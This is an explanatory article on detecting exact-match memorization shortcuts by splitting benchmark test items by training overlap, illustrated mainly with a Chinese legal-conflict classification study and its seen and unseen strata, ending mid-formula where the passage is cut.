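# Splitting benchmark test sets by training overlap to detect exact-match shortcuts in language models

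## What is being split, and what it is meant to detect

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to compare machine-learning methods. A new method may score higher than an older one because it does the task better, or only because some of the test material also occurs in its training data and it is better at reproducing memorized answers. Evaluators check for memorization by splitting the test items into those whose content occurs in the training data and those whose content does not, then measuring the improvement on each group.

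### One law, one local rule

Suppose a national law lets cities fine a restaurant up to 5,000 yuan for blocking a fire exit, and a city's own rule sets the maximum at 20,000. The local rule conflicts with the national law over the sanction. Reviewers in China check thousands of lower-level provisions for such conflicts by hand every year, according to *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026), which trains language models to classify the conflicts. The input is a pair of texts (X, Y), where X is the higher law and Y is the local rule, and the output is a single label for either one of four kinds of conflict or no conflict.

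A model can reach the right label by comparing the two amounts or by recognising the pair from its training data. Suppose a second city copied the first city's rule word for word, and the dataset holds both copies. If one copy is in the training data with its label and the other is in the test set, a model that stored the first can label the second without comparing the amounts. It scores as well on that item as a model that did compare them. Only a law and a rule that did not appear together in the training data can distinguish the two methods, because the model has no stored label for that pair.

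The extreme case is a lookup table, a program that stores every training pair with its label, returns the stored label when a test pair matches, and otherwise answers "no conflict". If 60 of 100 test pairs also occur in training with the same label, and 10 of the other 40 are true cases of no conflict, the program gets 70 right without any legal ability. A neural network doesn't keep such a table, but training can store particular inputs and their labels in its parameters firmly enough to have a similar effect.

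### Data, training phases and scores

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training data. The researchers use the validation (or development) data to compare settings, such as the number of passes over the training data, and pick the best. They keep the test data for the final score. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026), the training data often make up 80 to 90 per cent of the available data, and the test data often come from the same corpus.

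Language models learn in at least two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. In fine-tuning, researchers train it further on a smaller, more specific set. Fine-tuning pushes chatbots like ChatGPT towards answers that people rated highly, according to course slides from UMass, while a legal classifier is fine-tuned on pairs of texts with their correct labels. Some methods, including Liu and Tan's, add a further round of pretraining on the benchmark's own training data. So "the pair was in the training data" can mean several things. A pair in the fine-tuning data comes with its label, but a pretraining collection may contain the two texts without a label, or in separate places. Researchers call it contamination when test material appears in a model's training data in any phase.

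The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others. A lecture at Wellesley College has the example of a classifier that should find passages about smell for literary scholars: by labelling every paragraph "not about smell" it reaches 99.99 per cent accuracy and is useless. Two other measures expose it. Precision is the share of the items given a label that truly belong to that class, and recall (a technical term here, nothing to do with memory) is the share of the class's true members that the model found. F1 combines them:

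F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Evaluators can compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, called macro-F1. If 90 of 100 pairs have no conflict and 10 have one, a model that always answers "no conflict" has an accuracy of 90 per cent. Its F1 is about 0.95 on the large class and 0 on the small one, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. The ten conflicts together count as much as the other ninety pairs, which suits a task in which the rare cases matter most, but it also means that a few items in a small class can change the overall score noticeably.

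A baseline is an older or simpler method run on the same test items as a new method, for comparison. The gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's. If the scores are percentages, the gain is in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 83 to 84 per cent is a gain of 1 pp.

### Shortcuts, and the kind that needs an exact match

A shortcut is a way of getting answers right without doing the intended task. In an example from *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), casual reviewers give beers high ratings and professional critics, who write formally, give low ones. A model trained on such reviews may learn to judge their style, and will then mark a favourable review as negative because it is written formally.

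Thousands of reviews share a style cue, whereas the exact-match shortcut relies on the identity of one particular item, which the model answers by recalling a combination stored in training. Evaluators can test for a style cue by building data in which the link between style and rating is reversed, as Zhou and colleagues do. Reversing a correlation doesn't work for a stored pair, so evaluators have to find out which test items have a counterpart in the training data.

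For that search, the evaluator has to choose a key, the part of each item to compare with the training data. For the restaurant rule, the obvious key is the two texts together; for a trivia benchmark, it might be the question alone. A test item is an exact match when its key is identical to one in the training data, after any stated normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and extra spaces. Items with a match form the seen stratum, and the rest form the unseen stratum. The model may not remember a seen item, and a paraphrase that differs by one word counts as unseen even if the model treats it as the same item.

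Recall is useful if the same pairs of laws and rules will keep coming back in use, just as a clerk can give a good answer quickly by remembering that the office settled the same question last year. It becomes a shortcut when people read the score as evidence of how well the model would do on laws and rules that nobody has yet compared.

### How new is a new pair?

A test pair can be new to different degrees, because its parts may appear in the training data even when the pair does not. Suppose the training data consists of three labelled pairs: (Law 1, Rule a), (Law 1, Rule b) and (Law 2, Rule c). Four test pairs illustrate the possible levels of overlap.

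| Test pair | Level of novelty | What training could supply |
|---|---|---|
| (Law 1, Rule a) | The pair was seen | The label of this very pair |
| (Law 2, Rule a) | Both parts were seen, never together | Habits attached to Law 2 and to Rule a |
| (Law 1, Rule d) | One part is new | Habits attached to Law 1 |
| (Law 3, Rule d) | Both parts are new | Only what carries over from other laws and rules |

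If the key is the whole pair, the first row is the seen stratum and the other three rows together are the unseen stratum. The unseen stratum is mixed, because the second and third rows still have part overlap, meaning that an element of the test pair occurs in training with a different partner. Suppose Law 2 had appeared in twenty training pairs, eighteen of them conflicts. A model could answer "conflict" whenever Law 2 appears and be right most of the time without using the local rule. This shortcut does not depend on a stored pair, so splitting by exact pair does not remove it.

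The lower three rows come from work on predicting which drugs bind to which proteins. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) distinguish four settings: drug and protein both occur in training, only the drug is new, only the protein is new, or both are new. They separate the middle two because finding the targets of a new compound and finding compounds for a new protein are different practical needs. The legal task has the same asymmetry, since a new city rule under a national law seen in training is a different problem from a previously seen rule under a new law.

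When both parts of a pair are of the same kind, as with two proteins that may bind to each other, the two middle cases, where only one part appears in the training data, merge into one. Park and Marcotte therefore use three classes for protein pairs in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, but ask for four separate results for pairs of a protein and a drug.

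Neither scheme has a row for a pair that was itself in training. Their easiest setting, filling in the empty cells of a large table of drugs against proteins, corresponds to my second row. *Computational-experimental approach to drug-target interaction mapping* describes it as one where measurements exist for the drug and for the protein, but not for the two together. Text benchmarks need the extra row because the same combination can appear in several records.

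### Two meanings of "cold-start"

Papers often call tests on new material "cold-start" tests. The term came from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Many of these use collaborative filtering, which recommends to one user what users with similar tastes liked. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) explains that when nobody has rated a film, pure collaborative filtering has no ratings to use, so the system needs other information, such as the cast. The paper adds that the same problem arises with a new user, and that others had used the phrase for a young company with hardly any purchase records. To test recommendations for unrated films, Schein and colleagues removed every rating of the test films from the training data.

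Drug-discovery papers mostly use "cold start" in the same sense, with a drug or a protein in place of the film. The review *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* (Reza, Kader and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for tests on drugs that were absent from training, but the set-ups differ. Some studies pair one unseen drug with a known one, others use two unseen drugs, and others separate the drugs by chemical structure. The review recommends reporting these results separately.

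Liu and Tan use "cold-start" differently. Each of their items pairs a higher law with an expert's corrected version of the local rule, and they call an item cold-start if that pair does not occur in training. The law itself may well occur in training with a different correction.

The same kind of test item can therefore be described in opposite ways. If "cold-start" means an unseen combination, it includes a pair whose two parts both occurred in training, but never together. Drug researchers consider such a pair the ordinary, easy setting. A legal model that performs well on unseen combinations may still fail on a law that was absent from its training data, so its "cold-start" score is not comparable with one for unseen drugs. To avoid this confusion, each use of the term needs to specify what is new: the combination, one part (and which), or both parts.

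### Why a random split does not keep the groups apart

A random split assigns each record to either the training or the test data without comparing the records' content. The same pair can still appear in both, because two records with different identification numbers can hold the same law and the same rule.

The arithmetic is not kind. Suppose a pair occurs in *k* records, and each record goes to the training data with probability *p*, independently of the others. For a copy that landed in the test data, the chance that at least one twin landed in training is

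1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

With 80 per cent of the records in training, a test record whose pair occurs twice in the data has an 80 per cent chance that the other copy is in training. If the pair occurs three times, the chance that at least one other copy is in training is 96 per cent. Single parts recur far more often than whole pairs. If a test record contains a law that appears in ten records, the chance that the law also appears in training is above 99.999 per cent.

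More thorough shuffling would not help because the formula already assumes perfect shuffling. Park and Marcotte object to the usual practice because it divides pairs at random without regard to which parts they share. Reza and colleagues raise the same concern about drug pairs, where one drug can appear on both sides of the split with different partners.

Training and test text can also overlap when researchers cut a collection of abstracts into single examples and then split the examples at random, because examples from one abstract can end up in both sets. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* describes this problem and guards against it by checking that the two sets share no source articles. That check can still miss paraphrases, as the paper acknowledges.

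### A shortcut in the score, or in the gain?

When a test set overlaps with the training data, people often conflate two questions. The first is whether the model uses memorised pairs at all, which would mean its score relies partly on a shortcut. The second is whether the reported improvement depends on those pairs. The answers can differ for the same model.

Two invented cases, with scores in per cent, show how they come apart.

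| Case | Seen pairs, baseline to new method | Unseen pairs, baseline to new method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 to 95 | 60 to 66 |
| B | 80 to 90 | 60 to 60 |

In case A, both methods do far better on seen pairs. Memorization may well explain that gap, though the seen pairs might also be easier. But memorization does not explain the new method's improvement, because all of it is on unseen pairs. In case B, all of the improvement is on seen pairs, as we would expect if the new method's only advantage were that it memorized them better.

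The gain contrast summarizes this as the gain on the seen stratum minus the gain on the unseen stratum. It is −6 pp in case A and +10 pp in case B. Because each gain is already a difference between two methods, anything that helps both equally cancels. If the baseline and the new method rely on stored pairs to the same extent, the contrast can be zero while both scores are badly inflated. This is acceptable when the aim is to show that one method is better than another, but someone deciding whether to let the model review next year's local rules needs to look at the unseen scores themselves.

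## How the split is made and how its result is read

To split a test set by training overlap, an evaluator needs the training data, the test items and both systems' answers, and doesn't need to train a model. The computation is easy, but choosing what to compare and deciding how much a difference means take judgement.

### The procedure

1. Choose the key. It should be the part of an item from which a model could recall the answer. Settle on it before looking at the scores in each stratum, because someone who tries several keys can pick the one with the most pleasing result.
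2. Normalise the key, for instance by unifying capitals, spaces and punctuation. If the order of two parts doesn't matter, sort them. Put a separator between the parts, so that two different pairs can't run together into the same string.
3. Hash every training key. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical texts get identical fingerprints, and changing a single character gives a different one. Store the fingerprints from every phase of training in which the model could have learned the answer.
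4. Fingerprint each test item in the same way and look it up. If the fingerprint is in the store, the item is seen; otherwise it is unseen.
5. Leave both models alone. Take the predictions they already made on the whole test set and score them separately on the seen and the unseen items.
6. Compute the gain in each stratum and subtract.

With *S* for the score, the last step is

*G*(seen) = *S*(new method, seen) − *S*(baseline, seen)

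*G*(unseen) = *S*(new method, unseen) − *S*(baseline, unseen)

gain contrast = *G*(seen) − *G*(unseen)

Liu and Tan followed this procedure using MD5, a common hash function. They re-scored their saved predictions from eighteen training runs of each method on the two strata. Since the same trained model answers both kinds of item, a gap between its two scores can't come from a difference in training. Anyone with the prediction files and the data can repeat the split or try another key.

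If the score is accuracy, the overall gain is the average of the two gains, weighted by the number of items:

*G* = (*n*(seen) / *n*) × *G*(seen) + (*n*(unseen) / *n*) × *G*(unseen)

Macro-F1 doesn't add up like this, because the F1 of a class depends on all the right and wrong labels in the stratum together. If a class has no members in a stratum, its F1 there is either undefined or zero by convention, and the evaluator has to state which convention applies.

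### Three ways to gain six points

Suppose a test set has 400 seen and 600 unseen items, and a new method beats the baseline by 6 percentage points in accuracy. Three quite different explanations are consistent with that gain. Scores are in per cent.

| Story | Seen items, baseline to new | Unseen items, baseline to new | All items, baseline to new | Gain contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure lookup | 70 to 85 | 70 to 70 | 70 to 76 | +15 pp |
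| Real improvement | 70 to 76 | 70 to 76 | 70 to 76 | 0 pp |
| A baseline that already memorises | 95 to 95 | 60 to 70 | 74 to 80 | −10 pp |

In every row, the new method gets 60 more items right than the baseline. If the gain comes only from lookup, all 60 are seen items, and the advantage would vanish on a test set without repeats. If the method is really better, the 60 are spread evenly across seen and unseen items, and the split doesn't change the conclusion.

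As in case A, the gain over the memorising baseline does not come from the shortcut, because all 60 extra correct answers are on unseen items. However, the new method probably still uses the shortcut.

In the last row, the baseline already scores 95 per cent on seen items, so the new method can gain at most 5 points there. If the new method also memorised better than the baseline, the gain on seen items would barely reflect it. The negative contrast is therefore weak evidence about how much the new method memorises, and the case for a real improvement rests on the 10 points gained on unseen items.

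Actual results tend to be mixtures. A gain of 12 pp on seen items and 2 pp on unseen ones also gives 6 pp overall. If the strata are otherwise alike, which is a strong assumption, the method would have gained 2 pp on all 1,000 items without any repeats, or 20 answers. The extra 10 pp on the 400 seen items is another 40 answers, so two-thirds of the improvement would depend on the overlap.

### A key that is too narrow or too broad

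A wrong key puts items in the wrong stratum, and the resulting error depends on which way they move. In the pure-lookup case, a key that is too narrow might put 100 of the 400 repeated items among the unseen. The unseen stratum would then have 700 items, 100 of them with a gain of 15 pp, and its overall gain would rise from 0 to about 2.1 pp. The evaluator would report a small improvement on new material when there is none.

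If the key is instead too broad and 200 new items land in the seen stratum, the seen gain falls from 15 to 10 pp, but the unseen gain stays at 0. A key that is too broad is therefore safer than one that is too narrow for claiming that a gain survives without the shortcut, though it leaves a smaller unseen stratum.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) show how much the choice of key can change the count in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*. Each item in their benchmark consists of two sentences and a condition, such as "The number of people," and the task is to rate how similar the sentences are in that respect on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the original training and test sets under five keys.

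| Key | Matches | Share of such units in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The condition alone | 804 | 40.75% |
| One sentence alone | 1,196 | 27.08% |
| One sentence with its condition | 185 | 1.96% |
| Both sentences, in either order | 9 | 0.38% |
| Both sentences with the condition | 2 | 0.042% |

The condition "The number of people." occurs 520 times in the training data. Memorizing it isn't enough to determine whether two new sentences describe the same number of people, so a match on the condition alone supplies no stored answer. Repeated exposure to the condition may bias the model, for example toward the usual score for that condition, but that is a shortcut from partial overlap. The full item is the right key for detecting an exact-match shortcut, and only two test items match on it. That is too few to estimate a gain, but it shows that whole-item recall can't explain much of any score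 on this benchmark.

A key can also be too narrow because it identifies the record instead of what the model reads. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model that PayPal uses to sort records of AI coding sessions, for example by whether they are mainly coding. The model reads only a short automatic summary of each session, which includes the first 200 characters of the request, the number of turns and the file types. Weng and colleagues found that the summaries of 56 of their 200 test sessions also appeared in the training data. In 28 cases the same session was in both sets, and in the other 28 a different session had produced an identical summary. A key made of session IDs would have caught only the first 28, although the model cannot distinguish between sessions with identical summaries.

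Even when a test item is correctly matched to a training item, the training item may have no label for the question being tested. The model in that study answers three questions about each session, but the 28 repeated sessions came with training labels for only two of those questions. The third, about the kind of work in the session, had no label from that source. An evaluator who stores the label next to each training key can check for this, and can also find cases where the stored label is wrong for the test item.

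Normalisation raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, a study of mathematical reasoning, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used five kinds of match to find test questions in the training data. One of them ignored digits. This helps catch word problems reused with new numbers, but it also produces false matches, so they reviewed the candidates by hand. Ignoring digits would hide the conflict in the restaurant rule, which lies entirely in the amount of the fine.

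In Liu and Tan's data, 5 pairs of law and local rule occur in both the training and test data, compared with 387 pairs of law and corrected rule. Using one type of pair as the matching key would give very different strata from using the other, so a reader needs to know which one the evaluator chose and why. Both keys rely on exact matches, so neither detects paraphrases.

### Would the gain survive new training, or new test items?

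After measuring the gains, the evaluator has to decide whether they could be due to chance. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. The test items are also only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have included.

Resampling (also called the bootstrap) estimates the effect of either kind of luck. The evaluator draws a random sample of the observed results, allowing repeats and keeping the original sample size, then recomputes the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed gains is a 95 per cent confidence interval. Its meaning depends on what the evaluator draws. Drawing seeds while keeping the test items fixed helps assess whether the gain would persist if the models were trained again. To assess whether it would persist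 on a different test set, the evaluator draws items and keeps the trained models fixed.

Liu and Tan give both intervals for their main method, whose gain averaged 0.916 pp across the eighteen seeds. Drawing seeds gives an interval from +0.512 to +1.346 pp, and drawing items gives one from −0.413 to +2.250 pp. So the advantage on these 696 test items is quite stable under retraining, but another 696 items from the same source might show no advantage. They committed in advance to judging the method by the seed interval, which fits a claim about training, but the item interval matters more to a city that wants help with next year's rules.

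The opposite mistake is to account for variation between test items but not between seeds. Weng and colleagues also trained two nearly identical language models on the same data with the same seed. The main differences were some training code and the numerical precision of one calculation. On 7,371 test items their accuracy differed by 1.11 pp, with a *p*-value of 0.0046 in McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong to check whether chance could explain the imbalance. By that standard the two models really do differ, but this is hardly evidence for one training method over the other, since the methods were almost the same. Weng and colleagues therefore treat gaps below about 1.5 pp on that test set as unresolved, whatever the *p*-value.

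With several runs of each method, an evaluator can resample seeds and items together and recompute the gain contrast each time. If several test items share a key, resampling keys instead of items is safer, because a model that has stored the pair will probably get all of those items right.

### Testing the contrast itself

An interval above zero for the unseen gain shows that some of the gain remains without exact matches, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the shortcut. In the mixture described earlier, with +12 pp on seen items and +2 pp on unseen items, a large enough test set would put the interval for the unseen gain above zero, even though two-thirds of the improvement would still depend on the overlap. Nor does a gain that is statistically significant on seen items but not on unseen ones show that the improvement came from the shortcut, because the unseen stratum may be too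 small to detect a gain. To find out whether the two gains differ, the evaluator has to test their difference.

For accuracy there is a quick way to estimate how precise the answer can be. Score each item +1 if only the new method gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The gain *G* is the average of these numbers. If the two systems disagree on a share *d* of the items, in the sense that exactly one of them is right, the numbers have a variance of *d* − *G*². The standard error of the gain, which is its typical sampling error, is therefore

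SE = √((*d* − *G*²) / *n*) ≈ √(*d* / *n*)

since *G*² is usually tiny. Liu and Tan's unseen stratum has 244 items. If two systems disagreed on a tenth of them, the standard error would be √(0.10 / 244), or 2.0 pp, and a 95 per cent interval would reach about 4 pp either way. The seen stratum, with 452 items, would have a standard error of 1.5 pp.

The two strata contain different items, so their variances add up in the contrast:

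SE(contrast) ≈ √(*d*(seen) / *n*(seen) + *d*(unseen) / *n*(unseen))

With the same disagreement rate, the standard error of the contrast is 2.5 pp, about twice that for the whole test set. The contrast would have to be around 5 pp to stand out from the noise. These figures are for one trained model of each kind; averaging over many seeds reduces the noise, and using macro-F1 with rare classes usually increases it. Still, when a paper reports an overall gain of 1 pp on a test set of this size, a split can detect a heavy dependence on repeats but not a moderate one.

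For example, Li and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on answers to mathematics questions. One kept training the model on its own latest answers, and the other trained it on answers from its unchanged starting version. Their search flagged 67 of 500 test questions as present in the training data. On those 67, the model trained on its own latest answers was ahead by 19.6 percentage points, with an interval of 13.1 to 26.1 from resampling the questions. On the other 433, it was ahead by 25.1 points, with an interval of 22.1 to 28.2.

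Both gains are clearly positive. Li and colleagues did not test the contrast between them, but the widths of the intervals are enough to approximate it. The contrast is −5.5 pp, and the gains' standard errors of about 3.3 and 1.6 pp give it a standard error of 3.7 pp and an interval of roughly −13 to +2 pp. This makes it very unlikely that the method helps much more on flagged questions, as we would expect if it relied on a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the method helps less there. The models trained on the repeated questions without the official solutions, so a match here doesn't imply that a model stored the correct answer. Some of the 433 unflagged questions may also have a counterpart in the training data that the search missed.

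### When the seen items are simply easier

Seen and unseen items usually differ in more than whether they were seen, though the calculations so far have assumed otherwise. Items that recur are often short, formulaic or from a common class, and such items may be easy for any method. Taking the difference between two methods' scores removes part of this problem. But a method can't improve on an item the baseline already gets right, and it may help more on one kind of item than on another for reasons unrelated to memory.

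One control is to run a model that never saw the training data. Weng and colleagues used the public model they had started from, testing it zero-shot, meaning without any training on their task. In classifying sessions as mainly coding or not, it scored 83.9 per cent on the 56 overlapping sessions and 68.1 per cent on the other 144. It could not have memorised the overlapping sessions, so they must be easier. A crude rule based on file types and editing tools, with no model, shows the same pattern. The published figures imply that it scored about 89 per cent on the overlapping sessions and 67 per cent on the rest.

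The smaller of the two trained models scored about 92.9 per cent on seen sessions and 81.9 per cent on unseen ones. This 11-point gap is narrower than the untrained model's gap of almost 16 points. Training raised the score by 8.9 pp on seen sessions and 13.9 pp on unseen ones, a contrast of −5.0 pp. Without the untrained model as a control, an evaluator might have attributed the 11-point gap to memorization.

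The apparent good news rests on very few answers, a net 5 more correct on the seen sessions and 20 more on the unseen ones. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is at least about 5 percentage points, based on the lowest disagreement rate that fits those counts. The direction of the difference also depends on the scale. Training helped more on unseen sessions in percentage points, but it removed a larger share of the errors on seen sessions, 56 per cent (from 9 to 4) compared with 43 per cent (from 46 to 26). The strata are too small and their scores too far apart for the split to show which of the two readings is right.

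The model without fine-tuning must also have had no exposure to the test items. PayPal's sessions are private, so a public model is unlikely to have been trained on them. If the benchmark is public, its test questions may have been in the model's pretraining data.

Removing questions at random controls for the size of the test set. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, trained models to answer spoken questions and worried that some test questions had leaked into the training data through two artificial datasets, Krist and Quest. They removed every flagged question and computed the accuracy on the rest. Then they removed the same number of questions at random, 100 times, and counted how often the accuracy was as low as it was without the flagged questions. If it almost never was, the flagged questions had raised the score by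 more than chance would explain.

Udandarao and colleagues ran this test for four models on three test sets, and one of the twelve results was significant at the 0.01 level. In that case, removing the 23 flagged questions lowered accuracy from 50.3 to 48.0 per cent, and no random removal brought it as low. They conclude that contamination had no major effect. This is fair as a statement about the scores, but there are two things the test cannot detect.

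A small flagged group can't change the score much, even if the model memorised every question in it. One test set had 4 flagged questions out of 1,000, and removing them would lower a model's score by only about 0.2 pp even if it had got all four right. The comparison with randomly drawn questions also doesn't control for difficulty. Those questions are of average difficulty, so a low *p*-value may mean that the model memorised the flagged questions or just that they were easy.

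The same results suggest that contamination is a better explanation than easiness. Of the 23 flagged questions in the significant case, 20 had a match in Krist and only 5 in Quest. The published percentages imply that the three models trained with Krist answered 16, 17 and 18 of the 23 correctly (70 to 78 per cent), compared with 47 to 51 per cent of the other questions. The model trained without Krist answered 14 correctly (61 per cent), compared with 67 per cent of the others. The flagged questions were therefore no easier than the rest for a model whose training data contained few of them. With only 23 questions, though, a handful of different answers could change this conclusion.

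Evaluators can also apply random removal to a gain by recomputing the difference between two methods after each draw. Li and colleagues tested the worst case by deleting the 67 of their 500 questions on which the self-updating model had the greatest advantage. Its lead shrank from 24.4 to 16.2 pp. This lower bound of 16.2 pp holds even if the search flagged the wrong questions, provided that no more than 67 are affected. Such a bound is useful only for large gains, because a gain of 1 pp on 700 items is a net of seven answers and deleting seven well-chosen items reduces it to zero.

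The remaining control is to make the strata alike in whatever the evaluator can measure, starting with class. Suppose a new method gains 10 pp on sanction conflicts and 2 pp on pairs without a conflict, whether or not the items were in training. If sanction conflicts make up 80 per cent of the seen stratum and 30 per cent of the unseen one, the gains are 8.4 and 4.4 pp. The contrast of +4 pp looks like a shortcut and comes entirely from the mix of classes. Reweighting removes it. The evaluator computes the gain for each class within each stratum and averages with the same weights in both:

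*G*(stratum) = Σ *w*(class) × *G*(class, stratum)

With equal weights, both gains are 6 pp and the contrast is zero. Matching has a similar effect. It pairs each unseen item with a seen item of the same class, and perhaps of similar length, and ignores unmatched items. Neither method corrects for unmeasured differences, and both reduce precision, because reweighting lets a few items in a small class count heavily and matching discards data.

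Weights can balance the classes only if both the seen and unseen strata also contain some items of every class. In Liu and Tan's benchmark, all the test items without a conflict are unseen, so no set of weights can balance that class, and a fair comparison of the strata has to leave it out.

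## A legal benchmark cut after the fact

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *2,309 regulations filed with China's top legislature for review in 2025* (2025) that the national legislature registered that number of regulations and judicial interpretations for review during the year. Its reviewers look for rules that conflict with higher law. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* describes one of that year's cases, which concerned motorised three-wheelers for people with leg disabilities. National law allows these vehicles on public roads, but Hangzhou, Fuzhou, Nanning, Guangzhou and other cities limited them to holders of a local *hukou*, the household registration that ties a person to a place. The reviewers found the restriction unreasonable.

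Liu and Tan's classification task comes from LCR-CN, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. Each record contains a superior law, A, and a subordinate provision, B. The five classes are conflicts over responsibility, a condition, a sanction or a definition, and "no conflict". The *hukou* requirement looks like a conflict over a condition, and the 20,000-yuan fine for a blocked fire exit is a conflict over a sanction.

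For each conflicting pair, a legal expert also wrote a corrected provision, B̃, which removes the conflict with as few changes as possible. In the three-wheeler example, B̃ would be the city's rule without the *hukou* requirement. The model may use B̃ in training, but at test time it receives only A and B.

### Training on the corrected rule

Liu and Tan's method, TypedCSIP, uses these corrections. Their baseline learns only from A, B and the label, with extra weight on the rare classes. It is the strongest kind of single model in the benchmark's own paper.

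TypedCSIP trains in two stages. In the first, an encoder, which is a network that turns text into a list of numbers, reads the law together with one version of the local rule. Four outputs then each give a score *s* for one type of conflict. For a conflict of type *t*, training reduces the sum of three penalties:

BCE(*s*ₜ(A, B), 1) + Σ(all four types) BCE(*s*(A, B̃), 0) + Σ(other three types) (*s*(A, B) − *s*(A, B̃))²

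BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when a score points towards its target (1 for "present", 0 for "absent") and large when it points firmly the other way. For the restaurant rule, the first term pushes the sanction score up for the version with the 20,000-yuan fine. The middle term pushes all four scores down for the version corrected to 5,000 yuan. The last term penalises any difference between the two versions in the other three scores, because only the fine has changed. For a pair without a conflict, training pushes all four scores down.

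In the second stage, Liu and Tan fine-tune the encoder with a new five-way output on the ordinary labelled pairs. In the simpler version, they discard the four old outputs. In the replay version, they keep the old outputs and continue training them at half weight, in case the network would otherwise lose what it learned from them. Both versions use only the five-way output on test items.

The main test used the replay version on two encoders: chinese-roberta-wwm-ext (RoBERTa for short), which was pretrained on general Chinese text, and SAILER, which was pretrained on Chinese legal text. Both are BERT-type models, which are fairly small, read a whole passage at once and don't generate text.

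Liu and Tan registered the design publicly on 15 May 2026, before any of these runs. The registration fixed eighteen seeds. A short program had derived them from the fingerprint of an earlier registration, so nobody could choose seeds that favoured the method. To pass, the method had to beat the baseline by an average of at least 0.8 pp in macro-F1, and two kinds of 95 per cent interval across seeds had to lie above zero. The earlier registration covered a test of the simpler version with nine seeds. That test narrowly failed, with a mean gain of +1.09 pp and one interval running from −0.10 to +2.27.

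This time the method passed on both encoders. Macro-F1 rose by 0.916 percentage points with RoBERTa, from about 83.5 to 84.5 per cent, and by 1.288 points with SAILER, from about 83.3 to 84.6 per cent. On each encoder, sixteen of the eighteen seeds showed a gain. When Liu and Tan later ran the simpler version with RoBERTa on the same seeds, it gained 1.137 points. The replay had added nothing measurable, and the earlier failure was probably due to too few seeds.

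A gain of about 1 pp is small enough for overlap between the training and test data to account for all of it.

### Five repeated inputs and 452 repeated corrections

Only five pairs of A and B recur, so splitting the test set by the text the model reads would leave almost nothing in the seen stratum. But the 387 recurring pairs of A and B̃ cover 452 of the 696 test items, or 65 per cent.

The difference arises because several faulty rules can have the same correction. Suppose one city sets the maximum fine for a blocked fire exit at 20,000 yuan and another sets it at 10,000, in otherwise identical words. An expert would correct both to 5,000, so the two records have different provisions B but the same B̃. If one record is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a search for (A, B) finds no match, but a search for (A, B̃) does. Liu and Tan regard this repetition as part of the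 task, and the three-wheeler case supports them, since at least four cities had made the same mistake.

They therefore used (A, B̃) as the key. This is an unusual choice because the key differs from the test input, which does not include B̃. In training, B̃ appeared with the answer that none of the four conflicts is present, so a model that confused the 10,000-yuan rule with the corrected rule from training would answer "no conflict" and be wrong.

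A stored correction could still help indirectly. A model that remembered 5,000 from training might notice that 10,000 differs from it and conclude that the sanction is wrong. This is close to what an experienced reviewer does, and it would help with recurring rules. But it would not work for a law the model had never seen, so a score that depended on it would overstate performance on new legislation.

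Besides the matching correction, a model might benefit from remembering the faulty rule in the same training record, which has 20,000 yuan and is labelled as a sanction conflict. The test rule, with 10,000 yuan, is nearly a copy of it and probably has the same label. Both TypedCSIP and the baseline train on that labelled pair, but only TypedCSIP trains on the correction.

So if TypedCSIP's advantage came from stored corrections, it should show up mainly among the 452 test items whose correction also occurs in training.

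### The gain is on the unseen side

Liu and Tan cut the test set in two ways. The *revision cut* matches test items to training records by law and correction together. The *law cut* matches by law alone and is stricter, because an item counts as unseen only if its law appears in no training record. The table shows the replay version's gain over the baseline in percentage points of macro-F1, with 95 per cent intervals from resampling the seeds.

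| Test items | RoBERTa | SAILER |
|---|---|---|
| All (696) | +0.92 (+0.51 to +1.35) | +1.29 (+0.68 to +1.92) |
| Revision cut, unseen (244) | +3.14 (+1.83 to +4.32) | +2.35 (+1.11 to +3.51) |
| Revision cut, seen (452) | −0.31 (−0.80 to +0.20) | +0.82 (+0.12 to +1.60) |
| Law cut, unseen (148) | +3.28 (+1.70 to +4.86) | +2.60 (+0.88 to +4.20) |
| Law cut, seen (548) | +0.06 (−0.39 to +0.52) | +0.89 (+0.26 to +1.60) |

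The gain is larger on unseen items in both cuts and with both encoders. With RoBERTa, there is no sign of a gain on seen items. Liu and Tan conclude that the results are inconsistent with recall of exact pairs having produced the overall gain. From the law cut, they draw the same conclusion about recall of laws.

Because the strata contain different mixtures of classes, the paper does not try to explain why the gain is larger in one stratum or say which is harder. It adds the law cut because the revision cut leaves familiar laws among the unseen items.

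Neither cut was part of the registered test. Liu and Tan report that they chose the stratified analysis after seeing the main result. They had little freedom to pick a convenient key, because the recurring corrections are the obvious overlap in the data, the predictions already existed, and a cut by the law alone is the natural next step. Still, the registered pass rule doesn't extend to the strata, and the intervals for the strata describe a pattern found afterwards.

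### One class has no members in the seen stratum

The scores in the table are not directly comparable. All 122 test items without a conflict are in the unseen stratum of the revision cut and make up exactly half of it. The seen stratum contains only conflicts, but Liu and Tan still average over five classes there.

The consequence follows from the formula. Written in counts, as in scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the documentation of a widely used scoring program, F1 is

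F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

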